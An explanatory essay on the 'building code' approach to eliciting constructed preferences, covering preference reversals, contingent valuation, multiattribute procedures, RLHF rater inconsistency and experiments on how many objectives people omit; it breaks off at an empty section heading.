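# The Building-Code Approach to Measuring Constructed Preferences

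## Constructed preferences and the proposal for a building code

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question or making a choice, rather than recalls from memory. Most people know whether they like coffee, but far fewer know how many dollars a year cleaner air over their city is worth to them, or how much pay they would give up for a shorter commute. Many who don't know will still answer when an interviewer asks. Since the 1970s, psychologists have gathered evidence that people often form such answers on the spot, and that the wording of the question and the form of the reply affect what they say.

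An elicitation is any procedure that asks people for their preferences, such as a survey, an interview, a set of choices or a dialogue with an AI system. If an elicitation helps create the preferences it is supposed to measure, two competent interviewers can get different answers from the same person without either mishearing her. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) proposed handling this problem with a "building code", roughly like the one a city sets for houses. The code is a set of guidelines that an elicitation should follow so that the preferences people form during it are well constructed.

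### What measurement takes for granted

People ordinarily assume that preferences exist before anyone measures them. Economists have traditionally assumed that consumers pursue their own interests consistently, as McFadden (2013) recounts in *The New Science of Pleasure*, so an observer can learn their preferences from their purchases alone. This view assumes that a person already has a ranking of all options that is complete (of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitive (if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z). She chooses the highest-ranked option available, and when asked about her preferences, she reports part of this ranking.

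In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) uses a joke about baseball umpires, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, to compare the view that preferences are constructed with two other views. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". The first is like someone who reads their own preferences with some error, as one reads a thermometer. The second is like someone who knows their preferences as they know the multiplication table, and the third is like someone who has no preference on the matter until asked. Slovic thinks the third umpire fits the evidence best, at least for options that are complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar.

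The evidence concerns procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking give the same order of preference. Measurements of weight meet this requirement. To find the heavier of two stones, one can put them in opposite pans of a balance or weigh each on a sliding scale and compare the readings. If the two methods disagreed, one would suspect the instruments, because the stones have their weights before anybody weighs them. For preferences, choosing between two options corresponds to using the pan balance, and pricing each option separately corresponds to using the sliding scale.

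Choosing between bets and pricing them produce different preferences, and the difference runs in a predictable direction. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran one of their studies on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents. In a typical pair, the first bet offered an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24, while the second offered a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both have an expected value of nine chips. When participants chose between the two bets, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the first. This is called a preference reversal, in which two equivalent ways of asking favour different options.

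Slovic argues that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds, usually not far enough, whereas people who choose give the odds more weight. This inconsistency can cost them money. If someone prefers the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, an experimenter can sell her the long shot at that price, swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back at the lower price she puts on it. She ends with no bet and less money, and the experimenter can repeat the cycle.

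Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible artefacts, including weak incentives and the suspicion that people behave oddly around psychologists. They designed experiments to control for these artefacts and still found reversals. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later had participants compare each bet with a fixed sum of cash as well, to distinguish reversals caused by intransitive preferences from those caused by failures of procedure invariance. They found that 10% of the reversals were intransitive and the rest were failures of procedure invariance, mostly because people overpriced the long shot.

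Reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so people can learn to give consistent answers about bets. Such learning seems unlikely in a public survey about a wetland, where respondents answer once, get no feedback and face no penalty for contradicting themselves. Reversals are easy to find when people value environmental goods. When Julie Irwin and colleagues had people compare an improvement in air quality with an upgraded computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer.

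### A death in dollars

An experiment from the 1970s makes it hard to argue, for at least one kind of value, that people hold a firm dollar value and merely report it clumsily. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1979), in *Images of disaster*, a study of how people perceive the risks of nuclear power, asked respondents how serious a loss to society one death is, depending on its cause. According to Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 1993, each respondent received a standard unit of loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. Respondents then said how many times greater or smaller than the standard a death from a given cause was. The task covered 34 causes.

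Suppose a respondent already values a death from alcohol at $910,000. She should answer 0.91 when the standard is $1,000,000 and 91 when it is $10,000. If people held such dollar values for deaths, every multiplier in the group given the $10,000 standard should have been about a hundred times as large as in the group given the $1,000,000 standard.

The multipliers were nearly the same in both groups, even though the dollar unit was 100 times smaller in the second. For an alcohol-caused death, the geometric mean (the usual average for ratios) was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, equivalent to $910,000 and $8,900. In both groups, deaths from smoking and alcohol had the lowest means and deaths from pesticides and nuclear accidents the highest. Across the 34 causes, the correlation between the two sets of means was 0.94. The similar level of the multipliers matters because the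 correlation alone would prove little. It would be just as high if every answer in the second group had been a hundred times larger.

Procedure invariance fails here even if it concerns only order. Both groups' answers put the causes of death in the same order, but they ranked deaths against sums of money differently. The first group's answers imply that an alcohol-caused death is about nine times as great a loss to society as $100,000, while the second group's imply that it is less than a tenth as great.

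Gregory and colleagues read the result as a sign that people had reliable views about which deaths are worse and that these views were "not represented monetarily" in their minds. They allow for other explanations. Respondents may have treated the multiplier as a rating, with 1 as a natural middle, and paid little attention to the standard. That would explain the numbers, but people with a firm dollar value in mind should still have noticed a standard that was off by a factor of a hundred. Another reservation is that the two standards went to different people, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Most of the data in *Images of disaster* also came from two surveys, one at the University of Oregon and one among members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, with no sample of the general public. This is a serious limitation for learning how Americans rank causes of death, but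 it matters less for comparing the two standards, provided the two groups were alike.

The economists Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina offer a different kind of rejoinder in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency. They call a survey question consequential if the respondent thinks the answers may influence what a government or a firm does and she cares about the outcome. Such a question gives her incentives that vary with its format, so different answers to different formats need not mean that she lacks a preference. She may also be answering a different question from the one written, for instance by substituting a believable cost for an implausible one. The economists argue that economic theory makes no predictions about replies to inconsequential questions, so anomalies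 in those replies don't need explaining.

The deaths-and-dollars task looks inconsequential by that test, so Carson and his co-authors could set it aside. The reversals among bets are harder to dismiss, because they persisted when participants played for real money (one sceptical economist laid it on the desk in front of each participant). The rejoinder does establish that an odd survey result is not in itself evidence of a constructed preference. Anyone who claims that a preference is constructed has to consider what effect respondents thought their answers would have.

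### Architects, not archaeologists

These findings matter most for contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something no market sells, such as cleaner air. The interviewer describes a hypothetical market and a proposed change, and the respondent states an amount. When Gregory and colleagues wrote, economists had used the method for about twenty-five years, and a recent court ruling meant that large damage claims could depend on it. The 1989 ruling, by a US federal appeals court, concerned the statute that makes polluters liable for damage to natural resources. The court gave values people state the same standing as values analysts infer from behaviour, and it accepted that a resource can have value for people who never use it.

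The method had known problems. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that Toronto residents would pay almost as much to maintain fishing by cleaning up the lakes in a small area of Ontario as in the whole province. They concluded that people were paying for moral satisfaction, which a small good cause provides nearly as well as a large one. Gregory and colleagues suggest instead that respondents had no well-defined dollar value for either cleanup. People also demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, although economic theory predicts only a small gap.

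Many practitioners responded to such findings by calling for more careful surveys. Gregory and colleagues thought that care alone would not help, because careful work of that kind still assumes that a dollar value exists for the interviewer to find. If the survey builds the value in the course of asking for it, its designers should think of themselves as architects rather than archaeologists. Their task, in the paper's words, is "working to build a defensible expression of value". Because there is no true figure to compare the answer with, Gregory and colleagues propose five standards for judging the procedure.

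The procedure should accommodate the many dimensions of value. People value a lake for its scenery, its fish, its genetic diversity and the jobs that depend on it, and a respondent who is asked a single payment question has to combine all of these in her head. Experiments indicate that people who make such overall judgements use fewer considerations than they believe they do. The authors think longer information booklets do not solve this, because they tend to list facts about the project without anyone having first found out which features people care about.

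A valuation survey should minimise refusals. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents either declined to name a payment or named zero while reporting on other scales that they valued the improvement strongly. Gregory and colleagues expect fewer refusals if the interviewer asks what the good is worth without specifying who should pay.

A valuation should exclude irrelevant considerations. People may well want more money for a habitat that a detested chemical company carelessly spoiled than for one that a natural event destroyed, but blame has no bearing on the size of the loss under the statute. An overall payment figure combines blame and loss so that they can't be separated afterward. However, a researcher who wants to forecast a public vote should include everything that will sway voters, whether or not it is relevant to the loss.

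The method should separate facts from values. Other researchers had proposed teaching every respondent the relevant science. Gregory and colleagues call this impractical because most people are not technical experts and cannot quickly become experts. They give the factual questions to specialists instead. Specialists estimate how many fish will die, for example, and citizens say how much those deaths matter.

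Finally, the procedure should use a question that fits the case. If a factory poisons a lake and part of the damage is beyond repair, the question should be how valuable the lost good is. Asking residents what they would pay to undo the damage is odd, because they arguably already had a right to clean water and the law makes the factory pay. Asking what they would accept in compensation is no better, because the loss remains whether or not anyone pays them, and nothing limits how much they can demand.

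The exclusion of irrelevancies seems the least secure of the five. Someone has to decide which considerations are irrelevant. A statute can settle that in a damage suit, but most elicitations aren't governed by one. For example, an analyst who excludes blame may be excluding what the respondent cares about most.

Gregory and colleagues propose to meet these criteria by replacing the overall payment question with a structured set of smaller judgements. The method comes from multiattribute utility theory, a body of theorems about when one can put numbers on preferences and how to combine them. An attribute is a measurable feature on which people compare options. The method has four stages.

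1. The analyst structures the problem. She convenes between three and ten groups of people with a stake in the matter, each with three to seven members, and draws out what they value. The general headings branch into narrower ones until each ends in something one can count. For a spill in Lake Michigan, "scenic beauty" might end in the number of dead fish per acre of beach.
2. Participants assess each attribute over a fixed range, for example from 0 for no dead fish to 100 for the worst plausible number, and then weight the attributes against one another. The analyst inserts consistency checks, which are questions whose answers follow from earlier answers. Someone who says that the full change on attribute A matters twice as much as that on B, and that B matters four times as much as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C.
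3. The analyst computes a total. In the simplest case this is a weighted sum, U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where each u is the score on one attribute and each w its weight. Simple addition is legitimate only if the value of a level on one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others, so she has to probe for that. She then converts the total into dollars.
4. She varies the scores and weights to see which of them change the answer, and goes back to the groups about those.

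The ingenious part is the conversion into dollars, which in theory needs only one item whose harm score and dollar value are both known. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a ton of fish costs a fishery $3,000 and scores 2 units of harm. A unit is then worth $1,500, and a spill that scores 400 units in all comes to $600,000, without anyone having to name a price for genetic diversity. In practice the authors would want several such items to compare, and they mention real estate and "perhaps even the value of a life". But the conversion is only as reliable as the market for the item it is based on. The last suggestion therefore conflicts with their own evidence, since the 1979 respondents showed no stable dollar value for a death.

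Researchers disagreed about whether judgments of the parts deserve more trust than a judgment of the whole. Some economists held that people can state overall values reliably but cannot divide them up. Gregory and colleagues cite contrary work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, which shows that simple combinations of judged parts come close to the correct overall figure where that figure is known. This supports the procedure but does not test it, and they concede that, as far as they know, nobody had used it for contingent valuation of the environment. The procedure would also reach fewer than a hundred people, while an ordinary survey reaches hundreds or thousands. It might offend people who find it repugnant to put numbers on such things, and different groups might arrive at different totals. It would certainly influence the values it produced, in ways nobody could specify beforehand. Their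 modest defence on this point is that the process leaves a record others can inspect.

### The 1999 proposal

Payne and colleagues adopted the contrast between architecture and archaeology and extended it from environmental damages to the measurement of constructed preferences in general. They planned to describe the predictable faults that can occur while a person builds a preference, such as leaving out an objective, and to offer guidelines that mitigate them. The metaphor fits because building codes collect what builders have learned about how houses fail and require precautions against each kind of failure, without telling a client what kind of house to want. The metaphor is weaker for testing, since an inspector can load a beam until it breaks, but it is less clear what would count as the collapse of a preference.

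*Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002), which brought the building code to the attention of AI researchers, describes the clearest example of how the code pairs faults with remedies. The fault is that people avoid trade-offs. Someone comparing a job with better pay to one with a shorter commute would often rather not decide how much pay the shorter commute is worth, so she chooses on a single attribute. One remedy in the code is swing weighting, which asks how much an improvement from the worst to the best level of each attribute would matter. This makes her consider the actual ranges, since "pay matters most to me" means something different when the offers differ by $500 than when they differ by $20,000. Another remedy is feedback, in which the interviewer works out the weights that her judgements imply and shows them to her so that she can object.

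The code also includes a general standard, quoted by Carenini and Poole, that a well-constructed preference rests on "thorough processing of information (reason and reflection)". The processing should be transparent, and its extent should be "in proportion to the importance of the question at hand". Like the five criteria of Gregory and colleagues, this standard applies only to how people reach an answer. The clause about proportion makes the standard more practical, since few people would go through a procedure like the Lake Michigan one for a minor choice. But someone must still judge how important a question is before the person concerned has worked out what she thinks about it.

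Designers of AI systems often want to shorten an elicitation by finding earlier users who resemble the new one and using their preferences as a starting point. Carenini and Poole argue that even if the borrowed model is accurate, the new user has skipped the questions through which she would have formed her own view, so she may neither understand nor accept advice based on it. If they are right, some of the benefit of an elicitation comes from the work of answering the questions, and a system that correctly guesses her answers does not provide that benefit.

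The code applies when the purpose is design, meaning to help people form a considered preference, and much less when the purpose is to predict what they will choose. The journal printed the proposal with short commentaries by Schwarz (1999), in *Defensible Preferences and the Public*, and by Gregory (1999), in *Commentary on "Measuring Constructed Preferences"*. The proposal's subtitle begins with the word "towards", and the caution was justified. Well over a decade later, *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tested a procedure in which two managers of oyster habitat learned to make quantitative trade-offs on unrelated problems, practised on a familiar decision, and then turned to the decision that mattered. Their weights showed no sign of leaning too heavily on the most prominent attribute. The paper describes this as "initial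 steps" towards putting the code into operation, which is a fair description of a test with two participants.

An interviewer can apply the code in five steps, which combine its remedies with the procedure of Gregory and colleagues and the lessons of the reversal experiments.

| Step | What the interviewer does | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides whether the answers are for design or for prediction | She corrects "errors" that a forecast needed, or records ones that a considered preference should not contain |
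| Attributes | Lists what matters, together with the people affected, before asking for any judgement | People leave out an objective |
| Perspectives | Puts the question in more than one equivalent form | The answer depends on one wording or one type of reply |
| Trade-offs | Asks how much a stated change in one attribute matters against a stated change in another | People avoid the conflict and decide on a single attribute |
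| Checks | Asks questions whose answers earlier replies imply, and takes any mismatch back to the person | Contradictions pass unnoticed into the result |

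## Deciding whether the code applies

Before asking any questions, an interviewer needs to know what the answers will be used for and whether the person already has a settled preference. The building code is meant for design rather than prediction, and it is of little use when preferences are already settled, as with people who have bought the same coffee for ten years.

### Forecasting lunch and planning it

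Suppose a hospital canteen serves 200 people at lunch, and the manager wants to know how many slices of cake to order. She should ask people in the queue at half past twelve, when they are hungry, with the cake beside the till at its usual price and colleagues waiting behind them. Consumer researchers call this context-matching. Carenini and Poole describe it as reproducing every factor likely to influence the real choice, without trying to remove biases, so if 120 people say yes to cake, the manager orders 120 slices.

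A dietitian who helps the same staff plan their meals has a different task. In mid-afternoon, she asks what they want from lunch and has them weigh taste against price, how alert they feel at three o'clock and their long-term health. Suppose only 50 of the 200 now want cake. (All these figures are invented.) Neither number is a mistake. But if the manager orders 50 slices, 70 people will go without cake they would have bought. If the dietitian relies on the 120, her meal plans will reflect the smell of the cake and its place beside the till. The two women need different procedures, because the dietitian has to remove the influences that make the manager's forecast accurate. If the canteen moved the cake to the back of the room, the manager would have to ask again, but a good meal plan shouldn't change.

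Treating the dietitian's answer as the better guide for the staff also assumes that they would side with it themselves. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, prints emails from 2015 in which Kahneman argued that people often would. Kahneman thought that most people feel they express themselves better when they are calm and have time to reflect, and that many would say their "true self" eats fewer sweets than they do. He accepted that on some questions people have no such view and are dumbfounded when they see that their answers conflict. Sugden doubted that people identify with their calm selves so consistently. The dietitian can at least show each person both answers and ask which one they stand by. She should ask in the queue as well as in the office, since the reply may also depend on how hungry the person is.

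### Preferences learned from behaviour

Carenini and Poole argue that a system that watches what people choose, instead of asking them, can support forecasts but not design, because a choice reflects the strategy a person happened to use. People want to decide accurately, but they also want to save effort, avoid unpleasant feelings and end up with a choice they can easily justify, so their strategy varies with the situation. With weighted adding, a person calculates a weighted sum for each option, as in the Lake Michigan procedure, and takes the option with the highest total. With elimination by aspects, she drops every option that misses a minimum on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next attribute, until one option remains.

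Take a diner who on reflection gives taste a weight of 0.4, and health and cheapness 0.3 each. A stir-fry scores 55 for taste, 90 for health and 90 for cheapness, while a burger scores 70, 20 and 40. Weighted adding gives the stir-fry 76 points and the burger 46. In a hurry, though, she rules out anything that scores below 60 for taste, and she takes the burger. A program that assumes weighted adding has to find weights t, h and c that make the burger win:

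70t + 20h + 40c > 55t + 90h + 90c, or 15t > 70h + 50c.

If the weights sum to 1, t must exceed 0.77, so the program would give taste almost twice the weight she would give it herself. Its model may predict her next hurried lunch quite well, but it is a poor basis for advising her.

The inference would be safe if people always used weighted adding, but Carenini and Poole consider that assumption unrealistic in most situations. They still see some hope for learning from behaviour. A system that first identified the diner's strategy could infer from her choice of the burger that taste comes first for her, and a design interview could start from there. The system would have to keep tracking her strategy, because people facing an unfamiliar decision often switch strategies partway through.

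The same argument applies to the quick comparisons that developers use to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see alternative answers to a prompt and mark which they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a short scale of relative preference as the most common format. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these marks by scoring each answer. Developers usually model the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is an answer's score and σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

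Nothing in that formula represents the rater's strategy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions raters who prefer a longer answer because it appears more helpful, or who reward confidence when the answer is wrong. Such a rater uses something close to elimination by aspects, and the reward model will treat length and confidence as if she valued them.

Some ratings may not reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM dataset for people who had scored an identical exchange more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed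 on the spot. These are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' own view of which content people could have preferences about, which made greetings likely to be classed as non-attitudes.

Those scores were for single answers. For pairwise comparisons, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest in which ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, the second result is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers kept only the strong preferences for their model.

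If inconsistencies were random, a large dataset would average them out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that some may not be random, because raters who work under the same stressful conditions could shift in the same direction. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but do not report finding such a shift. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings concern clear differences in quality, about which people probably have stable preferences. They also accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn.

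Pairwise ratings aren't well suited to either forecasting or design. To forecast what users will like, context-matching would put the rater in a user's position, reading one answer to a question she really has. But a paid rater often compares two answers to a stranger's question, so her ratings should predict further ratings better than they predict what users will like. For design, someone would have to help the rater decide how much accuracy matters to her relative to brevity or warmth, and the usual procedure leaves her to do that alone.

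### Whether there is a preference to find

Charles Plott's experiments with David Grether had failed to get rid of preference reversals, but he still held that people have coherent preferences. He set out this view, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In Sugden's summary, biases can influence people when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough incentive and experience they make considered choices that reflect their stable underlying preferences. If Plott is right, an interviewer should supply practice and real consequences and then record what people do.

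Kahneman objected that Plott assumed rationality and used psychology only to explain lapses. He compared this to a theory of vision that explains illusions but not accurate sight. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them when they judge correctly. By the same reasoning, the process that produces a bad preference probably helps produce good ones too.

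Experiments have not settled whether people discover their preferences or construct them. Sugden and his colleagues found that violations of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, often persisted after repeated experience with real incentives. In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel call the evidence mixed but point to several experiments in which choices converged towards rational benchmarks. One of their examples appears to be a 2001 paper that Sugden co-wrote and cites as evidence that violations persist. Both readings can be correct if choices move towards the benchmark without reaching it. Convergence would not prove that people discover their preferences, since someone who constructed a preference in the early rounds and remembered it would also converge. Finding that people reach the same preference by different routes would be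 better evidence of discovery.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar at Stanford, gave another reason for believing that preferences can exist before anyone asks about them. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* he accepted that construction happens but argued that much of the evidence for it reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs, which makes them rely on whatever comparison is available. He also thought researchers had drawn sweeping conclusions from some key demonstrations that used rather unusual tasks. He had liked the pillow in the title immediately, and he saw this as a sign of a dormant preference.

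Simonson uses "inherent preferences" to mean stable dispositions that reside in a person "even before being tested" (quoted in Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008, *The Synthesis of Preference*). Another of his examples is the motion-sensitive remote of Nintendo's Wii console. Kivetz and colleagues are sympathetic but doubt that anyone has an inherent preference for a device she has never encountered. They think it more likely that she has a disposition towards lifelike games, which becomes a preference for this remote when she tries it. They also concede that it is hard to tell whether the pillow activated a dormant preference or something in the shop created a new one.

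James Bettman and John Payne, who co-wrote the building code, replied with Mary Frances Luce in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They call Simonson's notion of an inherent preference unclear and deny that stability is evidence against construction, since people can construct a preference and then keep it. They add that construction can affect how much people enjoy an option as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. If so, even a month of sleeping well on the pillow would not prove that the preference existed before the visit to the shop. They would rather study the conditions under which preferences become stable.

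For an interviewer this is the more useful programme, but Simonson's dispositions still have a place in it. Kivetz and colleagues recall a 1993 formula by Tversky and Simonson that combines the two views:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S).

Here v(x) is what option x is worth to the person in any context, g(x, S) is what the set of options S adds to or subtracts from that worth, and θ is the weight of that context effect. The interviewer needs a rough idea of how large θ is for this person and this question, but she does not have to decide whether inherent preferences exist in general. θ may be close to zero for a daily coffee, and it is probably large for the value of a wetland.

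### How experience settles a preference

If experience makes preferences more stable, it would help to know what kind of experience does so. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, ran three experiments on this. The first used annoying noises, because none of the 84 students who took part would have had preferences among them. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points that counted towards the student's pay. In the opening stage students met 20 noises or pairs of noises in one of four ways:

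- Some only read descriptions.
- Others read the descriptions and heard the noises.
- A third group made easy choices between two noises, one of which was as loud and as long as the other but paid less.
- The rest made hard choices, in which they had to give up something to get something else.

Everyone then made 45 choices between pairs drawn from ten new noises, and finally divided 100 points among the ten. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student later gave fewer points to the noise she had chosen than to the one she had rejected.

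Students who began with hard choices had fewer violations than those who began with easy ones, but none of the planned comparisons of total violations was statistically significant. Students also showed how sure they were by how far they moved a marker towards one of the options, and those who had made easy choices were significantly surer than those who had made hard ones. Students seem to have learned from the easy choices that choosing was easy, but not what they wanted. So if an interviewer asks people whether they are sure, the most confident answer may come from someone who has never faced the trade-off.

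In the second experiment, 182 students looked at pairs of familiar products such as bicycles and televisions. Half chose between the products in each pair, and half only read about them. All then estimated how important each attribute was to the average student and how wide a range around that figure they would accept. Those who had chosen gave narrower ranges, though the difference was only marginally significant. Because the students weren't rating importance for themselves, the experiment provides little evidence about anyone's own preferences.

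The third experiment tested people's own preferences. Thirty-nine students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens. They became faster and more certain of their weights, and the proportion of choices that violated their final ratings fell from 0.60 in the first half to 0.49 in the second. Some of this drop may only reflect timing, because the students made the later choices closer to when they gave the ratings. Choosing at random among three ovens would violate a strict ranking about two-thirds of the time, so the students' preferences were still far from settled after 12 choices. A few practice questions at the start of an interview probably won't settle a respondent's preferences either.

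### Signs of construction and the effort worth spending

Unfamiliar options are one sign that a person is building her preference as she answers. Carenini and Poole name medicine and finance as fields where this is especially likely. Conflict between attributes is another sign, since a person who has never had to give up pay for time has had no chance to learn how much that time is worth to her. The interviewer can ask whether she has made such a choice before, what she gave up and how it turned out. Hoeffler and Ariely's first experiment suggests that the interviewer will learn more from her answers than from how confident she is.

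The most direct sign that the code applies is an answer that changes with the wording. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the harm scores people gave to requests with the same meaning. One person scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 out of 100 and a reworded version at 0. Of 281 comparisons, 16.7% showed a gap of more than 30 points, though all of them came from three pairs of requests. Repeating a few questions later in different words is an easy way to check for this. But it won't reveal that a person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the interviewer meant something else, because that person's answers will be consistent.

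When a preference appears to be constructed, the stakes determine how much of the code is worth applying. A rough way to apply the code's clause about proportion is to multiply the chance that a careful interview would change the choice by the value of that change, then compare the result with the cost of the interview. Suppose half an hour with the dietitian costs $20 and has a one in five chance of producing a lunch that is better by $1. For one lunch, the expected gain is 20 cents, so the interview isn't worthwhile. If the choice becomes a habit over 220 working days, the expected gain is $44, which exceeds the cost. For a pension choice, even a 5% chance of an improvement worth $30,000 has an expected value of $1,500, enough to justify several hours of questions. The inputs are guesses, but they need care only when the expected gain is close to the cost, as it is for the lunch habit.

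## Listing what matters before asking for a judgement

When a careful interview is worth doing, the interviewer first lists the objectives and attributes the person should weigh, and only then asks for judgements. An objective is something a person wants from a decision, such as an easy journey to work, and an attribute is a way to measure it, such as minutes of travel. Without this help, people tend to judge on the few considerations that come to mind. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) quotes the 1999 proposal's description of this fault: people may work on the wrong problem, with "options or objectives that would not be most critical to them upon reflection".

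People seldom fill in what a question leaves out. Gregory and colleagues cite a study in which the amounts people said they would pay for various goods correlated poorly with several attributes relevant to the goods' value. They also cite evidence that people give a minor attribute more weight when the descriptions include it for every option but leave out other attributes for some options.

### How much people leave out

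Bond and colleagues asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. The students then read a longer list that the researchers had compiled, ticked every item relevant to them, and matched their own entries to the ticked items. A ticked item without a match counted as an omission. Two of the three groups had already chosen a business school and listed their objectives for that choice. The third group was still choosing a summer internship and had a week to think, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people.

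| | Full-time MBA students | Executive MBA students | Students choosing an internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the supplied list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Items ticked as relevant (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked items already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked items the student had omitted | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share omitted | 56% | 54% | 53% |

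In 1772 Benjamin Franklin advised a friend to add to such a list over time, because the reasons for and against a hard choice don't all come to mind at once. The week of thinking was a fair test of that advice, and the students who were given the week still omitted about half.

Many of the objectives students omitted were important to them. Of the full-time students, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had left out the one they ranked first. The figures were higher, at 79% and 35%, for the executive students, who ranked their objectives a week after ticking them, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The internship students rated every ticked objective from 1 to 9. The objectives they had listed themselves averaged 7.4 and the ones they had omitted averaged 6.8, a small but statistically reliable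 difference.

If students had left items out through laziness, those with shorter lists should have ticked more new items. Among the full-time students, however, the correlation between list length and new items ticked was slightly positive (0.18) and not significant. The number of omissions is less certain. Bond and colleagues think that students matched too generously, which would hide omissions. One student matched having a multicultural group of co-workers to having opportunities to interact with senior managers. But the supplied list could also make the number too high. The internship list had separate items for enhancing one's résumé, becoming more attractive for full-time jobs and working at a respected company. A student who wrote "looks good to employers" and matched it to only one of these would appear to have forgotten the other two. The figure of one half therefore depends partly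 on how finely the researchers divided the list.

The same paper describes a case outside the classroom. In 1995 Keeney began helping Seagate Technology, a maker of disc drives, set objectives for a software company it had assembled from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them about customers, shareholders and society, and let them amend their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. The managers agreed as a group that the combined list was what the company wanted, but they did not individually mark which objectives mattered to them. An executive can also accept a colleague's objective without having overlooked it, so the case is better evidence for asking several people than for how much each of them forgot.

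### Prompts that lengthen the list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people omit so many objectives. They had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them a longer list. Of the students who gave a usable answer about why they had missed some, about half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough.

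To check the first explanation, the researchers went back to the 2008 data and sorted the supplied objectives into four categories. The full-time MBA students listed an average of 2.60 objectives from their best category and only 0.58 from their worst. The researchers calculated that these figures should have been 1.84 and 1.36 if categories made no difference. But they had ranked each student's categories by how many objectives the student listed in each, and some category will come out on top by luck. If twelve objectives are split evenly among four categories and someone recalls six at random, the fullest category will have about 2.4 recalled objectives on average and the emptiest about 0.6. Those figures are close to the observed ones, so the analysis gives little support to the idea that people get stuck in one category.

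The experiments with prompts are more useful. In the largest, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts to list more.

| Second request | Objectives added (average) |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| People usually miss more than half, and what they miss is just as important; add any more | 2.77 |
| The same message, with a request for at least three more | 3.08 |
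| The same message, with a request for at least six more | 3.90 |
| The same message, with a request for at least nine more | 4.87 |
| The same message, with four category headings | 3.56 |

Just asking people to check their lists had almost no effect. They had to believe that something was missing, and they then added more when the target was higher. Adding category headings to the message made no statistically reliable difference (3.56 versus 2.77).

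Showing examples at the start may do harm. In another experiment, with 158 usable participants, one group of MBA students began with four sample objectives on the page. They later recognised, on average, 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who began with a blank page. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Students who began with category headings wrote longer lists than the blank-page group but also missed 7.9 objectives, so the headings made their lists more detailed but not more complete.

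### Whether a ticked objective was there before

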